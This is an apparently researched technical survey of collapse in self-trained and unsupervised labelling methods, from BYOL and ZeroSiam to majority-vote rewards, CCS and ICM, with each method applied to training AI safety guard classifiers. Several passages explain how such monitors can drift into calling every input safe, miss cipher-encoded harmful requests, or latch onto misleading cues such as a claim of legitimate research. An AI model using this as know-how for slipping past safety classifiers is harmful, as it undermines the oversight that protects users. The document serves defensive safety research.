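A binary safety classifier has one output, so it resembles the single-feature case. If the theorem carried over to it at all, the output would keep its overall size while the difference between harmful and benign inputs disappeared. Having many features in the hidden layers doesn't remove this risk, because a final layer with zero weights and a negative bias labels every input "safe", however informative those features are.

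### BYOL, SimSiam and moving-average targets

The methods that inspired this theory came from image recognition. BYOL, which Grill and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes two randomly altered versions of each image, such as different crops. An encoder and a predictor process one version, and training pushes their output towards a second encoder's representation of the other. The second encoder is a moving average of the first and receives no gradients, a restriction called a stop-gradient. SimSiam, which Chen and He introduced in 2021, keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient but replaces the moving average with the same encoder for both versions.

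Tang and colleagues note that both teams had found a near-optimal predictor to be important, which fits the theorem. But this may not fully explain why these networks are stable. Other researchers have pointed to regularisation, the structure of the predictor or the image alterations, and Tang and colleagues describe their own mechanism as a different kind of explanation.

SimSiam's success suggests that a moving average isn't essential. The proof also suggests this, because it doesn't depend on where the target came from. If a separate encoder supplies the target, step 1 still holds as long as the predictor is optimal for that target, and ΦᵀΦ stays constant.

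The source of the target affects what the feature learns. In the two-state example, suppose the target encoder stays frozen at (1, 0). The trained feature then settles at (0.97, 0.24) and still separates the states. If the trained encoder then becomes the target and training starts again, the feature settles at (0.90, 0.43), and after another refresh at (0.84, 0.54). After ten rounds the two values differ by about 1%. A moving-average target drifts in the same way, but continuously. Averaging slows this drift, and only freezing the target stops it.

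In Tang and colleagues' simulations, an encoder trained against a frozen random target learned something about the transitions, but much less than one trained against a moving target, and its progress was erratic. Any positive averaging rate gave results very similar to using the current encoder as the target.

The large agents that use these methods also learn from an outside signal. Tang and colleagues added self-prediction to an agent's training on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, and the agent did better on most of them. But it was also learning from rewards, which depend on what it does in each situation. The results are evidence that self-prediction can supplement an outside signal, but they don't show that it can replace one.

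### Conflicting examples as a cause of slow collapse

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, studied how collapse develops in a setting closer to classification. In an ordinary classifier, each class has a fixed label, and training moves only the inputs' representations. They gave each class a representation that could also move, and training moved each input's representation and its class's representation together. The loss is zero if all the representations, across every class, are at the same point.

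In networks trained this way on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept falling. The distance between the two closest class representations kept shrinking, and eventually the loss fell at the same rate as that distance.

One proposed explanation for collapse is frustration, meaning that some examples can't be fitted consistently because of wrong labels, poor data or a network that is too limited. In a simplified model, the classes stay apart if every example fits, but even a small share of frustrated examples makes them collapse.

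A small example shows why the collapse takes so long. Suppose two classes have 99 clean examples each, and one text appears under both labels. The representation of the shared text settles halfway between the classes and pulls both towards it. The clean examples don't stop this movement, because they follow their own class closely, but they slow it, because all 99 in each class have to move too. With squared error and gradient descent, the gap between the classes takes about 100 times as long to halve as the spread among the clean examples. The collapse starts sooner if more of the examples conflict.

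Yao and colleagues then added a shared linear predictor and stop-gradient to the digit experiment. Accuracy stayed high over 200 epochs (passes through the data), and the smallest distance between classes settled at a positive value. The loss stopped well above the very low values the collapsing model reached, so choosing the model with the lower loss would have meant choosing the worse one. The comparison uses a single run of each model, and Yao and colleagues warn that training can still occasionally collapse, especially when it runs longer.

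Safety data contain many borderline texts on which reasonable reviewers disagree. If a guard model is trained on fixed labels, this disagreement makes its verdicts less certain but can't make the labels converge. Yao and colleagues didn't test self-labelling, but their result suggests that even a few inconsistent items could contribute to collapse when the model rewrites its own labels.

### Penalising constant representations directly

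Other methods change the loss so that a constant encoder no longer minimises it. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo train a network to pick an image's matching partner from a set of candidates. If all representations are the same, the network can do no better than chance, and with 256 candidates the usual loss is log 256, or 5.55, far above its minimum. The main drawback is the need for many non-matching images, called negatives. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods depend on large batches, stored examples or a careful choice of negatives.

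Contrastive training also pushes apart the representations of any two different inputs. This is useful for learning general image representations, but two harmless conversations should get the same verdict. Contrastive training might therefore suit a guard model's encoder, but not its final decision.

VICReg and Barlow Twins compare features across a batch instead of using negatives. VICReg penalizes any feature whose standard deviation falls below a set level, typically 1, and also penalizes correlations between different features. The constant feature at the end of the two-state example would receive the full variance penalty. Barlow Twins computes the correlations between the features of two altered versions of the same images, then pushes each feature's correlation with itself towards 1 and its correlation with every other feature towards 0. A constant feature doesn't vary, so its correlation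 with itself can't reach 1. Chen and colleagues object that both methods assume large batches of randomly mixed inputs, while data often don't arrive that way during deployment.

A variance penalty on a guard model's verdicts would have the same problems as the class-mix targets discussed earlier. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a perfect classifier's verdicts, coded as 0 and 1, have a standard deviation of 0.0995, and a penalty that pushes it higher creates false alarms. A decorrelation penalty has no effect on a single output. Applied to the hidden features, both penalties could preserve information that the final layer needs, but they can't make the final layer use it.

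### Partial collapse and effective rank

Effective rank is a common measure of partial collapse in a representation. It is calculated from a table of the representations of many inputs. The table's singular values measure how much of it lies along each independent direction. Effective rank is e raised to the entropy of these values after each is divided by their sum. Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3. If one holds 98% of the total and the other two hold 1% each, the effective rank is 1.12, although an exact count of directions still gives 3.

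Hong used this measure on a recent form of self-prediction, in which a small network reads an image patch by patch and predicts the representation of the next patch. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, a related group of methods, use a separate target encoder to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image. The version Hong tested has only one network, with stop-gradient on the target. Hong compared it with a version without stop-gradient and with one whose target was the current patch, which the network can copy. The last column of the table shows how well a linear classifier identified the image from the network's best layer.

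| Images | Training | Final loss | Effective rank | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Next patch, stop-gradient | −0.926 | 17.1 | 87.3% |
| MNIST | No stop-gradient | −1.000 | 4.0 | 60.0% |
| MNIST | Current patch as target | −1.000 | 14.6 | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Next patch, stop-gradient | −0.958 | 21.0 | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | No stop-gradient | −1.000 | 2.1 | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Current patch as target | −1.000 | 18.1 | 31.2% |

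Without stop-gradient, the loss reached its best possible value and the representations lost most of their effective rank. The collapse was only partial, since the rank stayed above 1 and accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10 accuracy didn't fall, but a linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 32.1% there, so none of these short runs had learned much that could be lost. On MNIST, raw pixels scored 91.6%, better than any version in the table. Hong ran each version once, so the large drops in rank are more reliable than the small differences in accuracy.

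Effective rank counts how many directions a representation uses, whether or not those directions contain anything useful. On MNIST, the copying version's rank was nearly as high as the full method's, but its accuracy was the lowest of the three.

Effective rank also misses the collapse in the two-state example. By the theorem, ΦᵀΦ stays constant during training, and it determines the singular values of Φ, so the effective rank over the states does not change. For a single feature, the effective rank is always 1. When there are many features, subtracting the average representation before measuring helps because it removes any constant direction. For a single output, the standard deviation across inputs is the useful measure, and it falls from 0.5 to 0 in the example.

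Overall measures can also hide a loss that affects only two classes. Yao and colleagues point out that if two class representations merge, accuracy falls by roughly one class's share of the examples, or about 10 percentage points with ten equally common classes. They therefore track the smallest distance between any two classes instead of the average. If the only classes are "safe" and "harmful", a merger leaves the classifier unable to tell them apart at all.

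### ZeroSiam: the same asymmetry in a classifier

ZeroSiam, Chen and colleagues' method, brings the predictor and stop-gradient to a classifier that adapts by entropy minimisation. The encoder processes each input once, and the model then computes two verdicts from the same features. For the target verdict, the features go straight to the final layer. For the online verdict, they first pass through a predictor, a single linear layer that initially leaves them unchanged. The loss is

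H(online) + α × D(online, target),

where H is the entropy of the online verdict and D measures how far the two verdicts differ. D is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, and α is 1 in the main experiments. Training updates the predictor and the encoder's normalisation layers, with stop-gradient on the target verdict. The target verdict is also the one that the model reports.

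The online and target verdicts start out the same, so the encoder's first update is the ordinary entropy update. The predictor then learns whatever shortcut lowers the entropy fastest, such as favouring the most common class. This makes the online verdict more extreme than the target, and D begins to pull it back. Chen and colleagues found that the predictor moved further from its starting point when the incoming images were more imbalanced, which fits this account.

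Chen and colleagues tested ZeroSiam on ImageNet-C with five networks. The table gives average accuracy when the images arrived one class after another, when all 15 kinds of corruption were mixed together, and when the model adapted only to images it had originally misclassified. In that last test, they measured accuracy on the full set of images afterwards.

| Method | Classes in order | Mixed corruptions | Adapted to its own errors |
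|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| Tent | 30.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| SAR | 38.8% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| EATA | 40.7% | 42.9% | 33.5% |
| COME | 42.5% | 34.4% | 33.6% |
| DeYO | 43.1% | 38.1% | 29.8% |
| ZeroSiam | 52.9% | 44.2% | 52.0% |

ZeroSiam had the best average in all three tests, although the margin with mixed corruptions was small and other methods beat it on two of the five networks. It took 193 seconds to process 50,000 images, the same as Tent, while SAR took 382. On one network, ZeroSiam beat Tent by 11.3 to 28.2 percentage points across a range of encoder learning rates, so its gains don't depend on choosing one particular rate.

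The last column is the most striking, because every verdict the model learned from was initially wrong. But Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they say that accuracy improved for every network and corruption. Their detailed results show ResNet50's accuracy falling from 69.3% to 60.2% on brightened images, from 52.3% to 45.4% on JPEG-compressed images and from 47.3% to 44.3% on frosted ones.

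They also adapted a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, while it solved math problems. Its average accuracy over four sets of problems rose from 24.6% to 28.6%, compared with 25.4% for Tent. The largest gain, from 3.3% to 13.3%, was three more correct answers on a set of 30 competition problems.

One ablation suggests that ZeroSiam works somewhat differently from the process in Tang and colleagues' theorem, whose proof requires the best possible predictor at every moment. On one network, a fixed predictor with random changes, which never learns, raised Tent's accuracy from 47.3% to 60.7%, while a trained predictor raised it to 64.1%. Most of the benefit came simply from making the two verdicts different.

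### What ZeroSiam does not guarantee

The constant-output check shows that constant verdicts can still minimize the loss, although Chen and colleagues argue that the asymmetry rules them out. If the predictor leaves the features unchanged and the model outputs "safe" with near certainty for every input, the two verdicts are identical and nearly certain. The entropy and the divergence then both approach zero, their lowest possible value. As with stop-gradient in self-predictive learning, any protection has to come from the path that training takes.

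Their theorem about that path assumes part of what it is meant to prove. It shows that the entropy of the online verdict stays above zero as long as the target verdict gives every class at least some minimum probability, but that condition already rules out a collapsed target. The theorem also requires α to exceed a threshold that depends on the initial loss, whereas the main experiments simply set α to 1.

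The earlier example of 98 benign items with logit −1 and 2 harmful items with logit +1 shows what the path can depend on. Suppose the encoder can change only a shared bias b, and the predictor can only add its own constant c to the logit. Each step pushes b and c in the same direction, and the push fades as the online verdict moves away from the target. The result depends on how fast the predictor learns compared with the encoder:

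| Predictor's learning rate | Where b stops | Harmful items' final logit | Verdict on harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (the same as Tent) | It keeps falling | Below zero | Safe |
| Equal to the encoder's | −1.16 | −0.16 | Safe |
| Ten times the encoder's | −0.08 | 0.92 | Harmful |
| Predictor always optimal | 0 | 1 | Harmful |

The last row follows the logic of Tang and colleagues' proof. Whenever b has a gradient, so does c, so b stops moving once c is optimal. With a slower predictor, part of the shift goes into the encoder, and at equal learning rates that part is enough to change the verdict on both harmful items to "safe". ZeroSiam's real predictor is a full linear layer and can do more than add a constant, so these numbers don't predict how a real guard model would behave. Chen and colleagues used a predictor rate ten times the encoder's for three of their image networks, five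 times for another, and equal rates for the fifth and for the language model. The image network with equal rates still adapted well on ImageNet-C. A builder who tries the method on a guard model should still treat the ratio of the two rates as a safety setting and test several values.

Chen and colleagues' experiments don't test the kind of imbalance that causes the drift in this example. When their images arrived in class order, one class dominated for a while, but all 1,000 classes were equally common over the whole stream. Harmful conversations are rare throughout a guard model's traffic, so no later run of harmful examples would push the bias back.

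## Choosing which model produces the labels and when they are refreshed

In the two-state example, a frozen target kept the feature informative, while refreshed and averaged targets only slowed its drift towards a constant. Stop-gradient holds the target still only while training computes one update, so the choice between these targets remains. A developer who trains a guard model on pseudo-labels also has to choose a teacher, the model that produces the labels. The table compares the options, including a frozen checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). With any teacher, the developer can also reword each input and use the verdict on one wording as the label for the other.

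| Source of the labels | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | Almost nothing extra, if training already samples its answers | Errors enter the next labels at once |
| Frozen checkpoint | One labelling pass | The labels never improve |
| Periodic relabelling | A labelling pass at every refresh | Errors enter at every refresh |
| Moving average | A second copy in memory, which has to answer every training input | Errors enter gradually |
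| Second wording | A rewritten version of each input, and answers to both | The rewrite may change the correct verdict |

These compute and memory demands matter most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because each label may take several long answers. *RoiRL* labels and trains in offline rounds instead of having the current model vote continuously. It saves memory partly by dropping the reference model, an extra copy that reinforcement learning often keeps to limit how far the trained model moves from it.

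### How one vote shapes the next

Suppose a guard model samples its verdicts and calls a conversation "harmful" with probability p = 0.30. In each round the developer draws three verdicts, takes the majority as the label, and trains the model until its probability of answering "harmful" matches the probability that the label is "harmful". All three verdicts are "harmful" with probability p³, and exactly two are with probability 3p²(1−p). The new probability is the sum, 3p² − 2p³.

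A starting value of 0.30 falls to 0.216, 0.120, 0.040 and 0.005 over four rounds. If the conversation is harmful, the model goes from catching it three times in ten to almost never. If the model starts at 0.70 instead, the same formula gives 0.784, 0.880, 0.960 and 0.995, so a correct majority grows just as fast as a wrong one. The only value between 0 and 1 that stays unchanged is 0.5, and it is unstable because each round makes a small gap from 0.5 about one and a half times as large. The shift is faster with more verdicts per vote. With five, 0.30 falls to 0.163 in one round.

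The table shows the same conversation under four teachers. In the moving-average column, the teacher's probability after each round is 90% of its old value plus 10% of the student's.

| Round | Current model | Refreshed every five rounds | Moving average | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.216 | 0.206 | 0.216 |
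| 4 | 0.005 | 0.216 | 0.184 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.216 |

If the teacher is updated from the student in any way, the probability falls toward zero, and the update schedule only determines how fast. Updating more slowly still helps, because it leaves time to test the student before its verdicts become labels. With a frozen teacher, the vote lowers the probability once, to 0.216, and it stays there however long training lasts.

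The drift in this example comes from taking a vote. If the label were a single sampled verdict, it would be "harmful" 30% of the time, and training would leave the probability at 0.30 on average, although a run of chance results could still push it to one extreme. Any sampling rule that favours the likelier verdict brings the drift back. For example, sampling at half the normal temperature, which makes the samples less random, lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.155 in one round. Using the current model as the teacher doesn't always lead to collapse, though. *Online SFT for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains a language model on answers its latest version has just written, with no reward and as few as one answer per question, and reports better reasoning.

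### What a vote can improve

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* measured the gains from periodic relabelling on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. Its smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, solved 31.0% of the puzzles on a single attempt before training and 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after one, two and three rounds. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, so the model mostly became more likely to give answers that it could already find. It still did worse than it did when trained on correct labels, while a 12-billion-parameter version that also revised its answers did nearly as well as with correct labels. Nothing collapsed, but three rounds is a short test, and the gain had already shrunk to less than a percentage point by the third.

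A conventional guard model may not be able to gain in this way. It computes one probability and flags the conversation if that probability is above a threshold, usually one half. The conversation at 0.30 is already judged "safe" without voting, and a vote among samples would most likely give the same verdict. Training on the votes can then correct the model only indirectly, when what it learns from one conversation changes its verdict on another. A guard model that reasons in text before it decides is a better candidate, because its verdict can vary from run to run and the majority may be more reliable than a single run. This is an inference from how the two designs work, since neither experiment used a guard model.

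Voting also works only when the majority is right. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues observe that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority, so majority voting undervalues them. A guard model would probably have this problem with a new kind of attack that looks harmless.

### Collapse under majority-vote rewards

In reinforcement learning, the vote determines which answers are rewarded. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* sampled 32 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and rewarded those that matched the majority. The update depends on the difference between each answer's reward and the average reward of the other 31. If 20 answers agree, their rewards are each 0.39 above that average and the remaining 12 are each 0.65 below it, so the majority answer becomes more likely. When all 32 agree, the differences are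 zero and the problem no longer changes the model.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the result as a proposition. For a given prompt, gradient ascent on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This is the three-vote example carried to its limit. But the proposition treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict that a model will give the same answer to every prompt. The model could become certain of different answers to different prompts.

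Both outcomes occurred in the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model came to answer nearly every problem consistently, and its accuracy stayed high. When it was trained on DAPO, a much larger and harder collection, its accuracy on separate test problems rose and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps it answered 1 to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text, even though the reward included a penalty for moving away from the original model.

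The proposed explanation for the difference is plausible but conjectural. With 30 problems, the model soon agrees with itself on all of them, and the updates fade. A large collection keeps supplying new problems on which the model's answers disagree, and the model can remove all the disagreement at once by giving the same answer to every problem. A guard model is closer to the large-collection case because it receives a constant supply of new conversations and has only two answers to choose from.

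Collapse also depended on how hard the problems were. On MATH-12K, an easier collection, training on majority votes helped about as much as training on correct answers, with no collapse. Keeping only the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse through three passes over the data, even when problems were selected only by how strongly the model's own votes agreed, which requires no correct answers. For a guard model, selecting examples this way would, like a confidence filter, remove many of the harmful conversations from training.

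Early stopping also worked. Performance peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so holding out 1% of DAPO with its correct answers was enough to choose a good stopping point. A guard model needs a held-out sample chosen to include enough harmful conversations. A random 1% of the 10,000 conversations in the earlier example would contain only about one, too few to detect a falling true-positive rate.

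Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same pattern with other models. They trained models on 1,024 problems and compared rewarding correct answers, agreement with a majority vote, and the model's own certainty. With majority voting, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Only the models with extra mathematical training showed real improvement from voting. Rewarding certainty caused collapse in every setting.

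The starting model therefore matters a great deal, as Rahman and colleagues found when they changed it. Under majority voting, the standard instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B stayed flat or got worse. They then took the base version and trained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions to 43,500 problems with the reasoning written out. Majority voting did improve this model, but not when the reasoning was left out of the worked solutions. They attribute the difference to how well a model's reasoning supports its answers. The three-vote example suggests a simpler partial explanation, which is that voting has more correct answers to amplify if they are more common before it starts. Under either explanation, it makes sense to measure a classifier against outside labels before using its votes as labels.

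### Averaged teachers and reworded questions

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of separating the reward from the current model's answer to the same question. Version I rewords every question and uses the majority answer to each wording as the label for the other. Version II takes its labels from a vote among answers generated by a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher follows the student quickly at first and more slowly later in training. Version II reuses the reference model as the teacher, so it doesn't need an additional model in memory, but the teacher must generate its own answers. Version III combines the two methods.

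The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on the MATH dataset, on four sets of mathematics problems. The means are calculated from the other columns.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% | 60.3% |
| Majority votes | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% | 58.6% |
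| Version I, reworded questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% | 60.3% |
| Version II, averaged teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% | 60.3% |
| Version III, both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% | 59.9% |

On average, versions I and II match training on correct answers and beat plain majority voting by 1.7 percentage points. Plain voting did better than all three versions on AIME24, the hardest set, and combining the remedies didn't help. The GSM8K scores are high, but some of the gain probably comes from learning to give answers in the expected form, because the untrained model scored far lower on these school-level word problems than on the harder MATH500. Over all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods on mathematics, and 7.49% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

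These scores are weak evidence about stability, because the majority-vote model in the table hadn't collapsed either. In the training curves, which are better evidence, competing methods collapse and Co-rewarding doesn't. Even so, all three versions fail the constant-output check, because a model that gives the same answer to every wording of every question earns the full reward if its teacher does the same. Zhang and colleagues sometimes say that Co-rewarding prevents collapse, but their reasoning supports only their more cautious claim that it makes a collapsed solution harder to reach.

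Adding a second wording of a harmful request can correct the label if that wording exposes the harm clearly enough. In the three-vote example, suppose the model flags one wording with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.80, and training moves each probability in small steps towards the other wording's majority vote. The two probabilities approach each other and then both rise to 1, because their average starts at 0.55, above one half. If the second wording starts at 0.60 instead, the average is 0.45, and both probabilities fall to 0, so the two wordings end up agreeing on the wrong verdict.

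Rewording is also riskier for safety than for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues note that their labels may depend on the quality of the rewording, but changing the setting or phrasing of a mathematics problem usually doesn't change its answer. Rewording a request can change whether it is harmful. For example, if a rewrite turns a demand for working instructions into a general question about the subject, the correct verdict changes, and training on the pair would teach the model to ignore the difference.

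### What a frozen teacher fixes and what it leaves

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also tested fixed labels, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes collected from the model beforehand. Training was much more stable than with continually refreshed votes, and performance was comparable. The paper also reports that a model's votes improve as it trains, which is the usual argument for refreshing them. The later votes may be better, but in these runs the improvement was too small to produce a clearly better model, and refreshing made collapse possible. A model that starts out weak has more to gain from new labels. Its developer can still keep the teacher frozen between refreshes and replace it only after the student outperforms it on labels from an independent source.

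For a guard model, a frozen teacher removes the feedback that leads to a constant verdict. The student can't make its labels easier by changing its own answers, so it is still penalized for answering "safe" when the teacher's label is "unsafe". This protection lasts only as long as the labels stay independent of the student. The student's starting weights are a separate choice, and a developer updating a deployed detector may restart training from the base model each time.

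The teacher's own errors remain, and a student that fits its labels exactly will repeat all of them. In the earlier example, the teacher missed 20 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 198 benign ones. Only 2.2% of its 10,000 labels are wrong, but 71% of its "harmful" labels are wrong.

A student can sometimes do better than its labels. Rahman and colleagues tested this in language models by taking a random share of 2,048 training problems and replacing each correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong one, the kind of mistake a frozen copy of the model would make. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly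 the same however many labels were wrong, so it did not reveal the decline.

A guard model will probably tolerate fewer wrong labels than this. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, but a binary verdict has only one, the opposite verdict. If a random half of the labels are wrong, the labels carry no information about harm, and if 70% are wrong, a student that learned them perfectly would be right 30% of the time.

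Rahman and colleagues also chose the problems to mislabel at random, which left correctly labelled problems of the same kind in the training set. A teacher's mistakes usually have something in common. Suppose the 100 harmful conversations consist of ten examples each of ten kinds. If the teacher misses two of each kind, the student still trains on eight correctly labelled examples of every kind and may learn to flag the other two. But if the 20 missed conversations are all the examples of two kinds, say requests written in two ciphers that the teacher can't read, all 20 are labelled "safe" in the training set. The student then has no examples that teach it to flag these kinds, and a larger or better student will learn the mistake more reliably.

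Using more teachers can help with some of these errors. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* studies how a confidently wrong model rewards its own mistakes. Its method estimates rewards with an ensemble of models and uses their disagreement to select training examples. If one member can read the ciphers, its disagreement with the others flags those requests. But if none can, they all label the requests "safe", and no refresh schedule will correct those labels without new ones from someone who can read the ciphers.

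## Constraining the labels when no ground truth is available

The teachers in the last section judge one conversation at a time, so a confident mistake goes straight into the training data. Unsupervised elicitation assumes that a pretrained language model already represents what is true or harmful, and instead looks for labels that are consistent with each other. For example, a statement and its opposite should not both be labeled true. A label that conflicts with the others can then be changed. But giving every example the same label can also be perfectly consistent, so each method needs a way to rule that out.

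### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which ignores the model's answers and reads its internal representations. CCS turns each yes-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the representation of a statement as its input, gives each statement a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement, the loss on one question is

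(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when at least one probability is 0. The table applies both terms to the question "Is this message harmful?"

| Probe's output for every message | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about both statements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
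| Both statements true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both statements false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best single value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always "harmful" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that gives every statement the same probability p can't reach zero loss. Only the confidence term penalises p = 0.5, only the consistency term penalises p = 0, and both penalise p = 1. However, a probe can still reach zero loss by giving every message the same verdict, for example by accepting all the "No" statements and rejecting all the "Yes" statements.

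CCS prevents a constant verdict with a step before training. It subtracts the average representation of the "Yes" statements from the representation of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements, to remove the trace of the final word. Because the probe's raw score is linear, both groups then have the same average score. The verdict is "harmful" when a message's "Yes" statement scores higher than its "No" statement. With equal averages, this can't be true of every message, and it can't be false of every message unless the two scores tie each time. This holds only for the data used to compute the averages. It also rules out a constant verdict when one would be correct, as in an hour of traffic that contains no harm.

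Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with equal numbers of each label. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, excluding one model that had been trained on most of these datasets. Asking the models directly, with the threshold shifted so that half the answers were positive, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When they put a series of absurd answers before each question, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, but its CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

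The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups contains the true statements. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result, which requires correct labels. They suggest that a model could in principle identify the true group without labels, because joining a statement from each group with "and" must give a false statement. Someone building a guard model would have to identify the groups correctly, since the wrong choice reverses every verdict.

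### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe has zero loss if it answers "Yes" with certainty when a question has an odd number of words and "No" with certainty when it doesn't. The same holds for any other property that a question either has or lacks. For less certain probes, replacing p with 1 − p for both statements of any chosen questions flips the verdicts on those questions but leaves a symmetric version of the loss unchanged.

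The proofs show that such probes exist, but training might not find them, and a linear probe might not be able to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and training probes on the representations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, they included the opinion of a character called Alice in the prompt, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the sentiment. In a third test, they stated in the prompt that Alice always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers on company texts, though they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

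A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the representations still contained the right information. Probes on the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL were harder to mislead, but they mostly predicted Alice's opinion once she had repeated it several times.

The consistency term seems to contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tested a method without it, which finds the direction in which the differences between paired statements vary most. Its accuracy averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 percentage points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Both seem to pick up whatever feature stands out most. In a chat log, that could be the user's claim that a request is for legitimate research, although neither group tested a safety classifier.

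### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the labels themselves and then train the model on them. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each set of labels the score

U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability is the sum over all items of log P(label | item, all the other labelled items), where P is the pretrained model's probability. The model predicts each label given the other items and their labels as examples. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model recognises.

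Wen and colleagues acknowledge that giving every item the same label can inflate this sum. Suppose a model learns nothing from the texts of 100 messages and predicts each label only from how often it appears among the other 99, giving it a probability of (count + 1) / 101. If all 100 labels are "safe", the sum is −1.0. If one is "harmful", the sum is −6.6, and if half are, it is −70. Relabelling the one harmful message as "safe" therefore raises the sum, unless the model can predict the "harmful" label from the text well enough to outweigh the frequencies.

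The second part of the score is meant to prevent this. It counts pairs of labels that break a logical rule. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and two different answers to the same question can't both be correct.

The search works as follows:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, usually eight.
2. It picks another item, favouring those that share a rule with an item already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely. It can also pick an item again and change its label.
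3. If the new label breaks a rule, it tries the permitted combinations for the two items and chooses the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and declines, so the search becomes stricter.

The repair in step 3 matters because the penalty for contradictions can be too weak. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. Suppose 100 comparisons form 50 opposite pairs and every label is "true". The formula counts each contradiction twice, so U is about −50 − 100 = −150. A set without contradictions scores higher only if the model predicts its labels with an average probability above about 97%. At 90%, it scores −527. Wen and colleagues added the repair step because they found that maximising U alone left many contradictions.

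Without the logical rules, ICM's search almost always ended with the same label on every example in Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where the model judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The rules are therefore essential for some tasks, and it is hard to know in advance which ones.

### Accuracy, and preferences the model cannot know

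The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3 models on labels from different sources. For CCS, it shows the accuracy of the best probe.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
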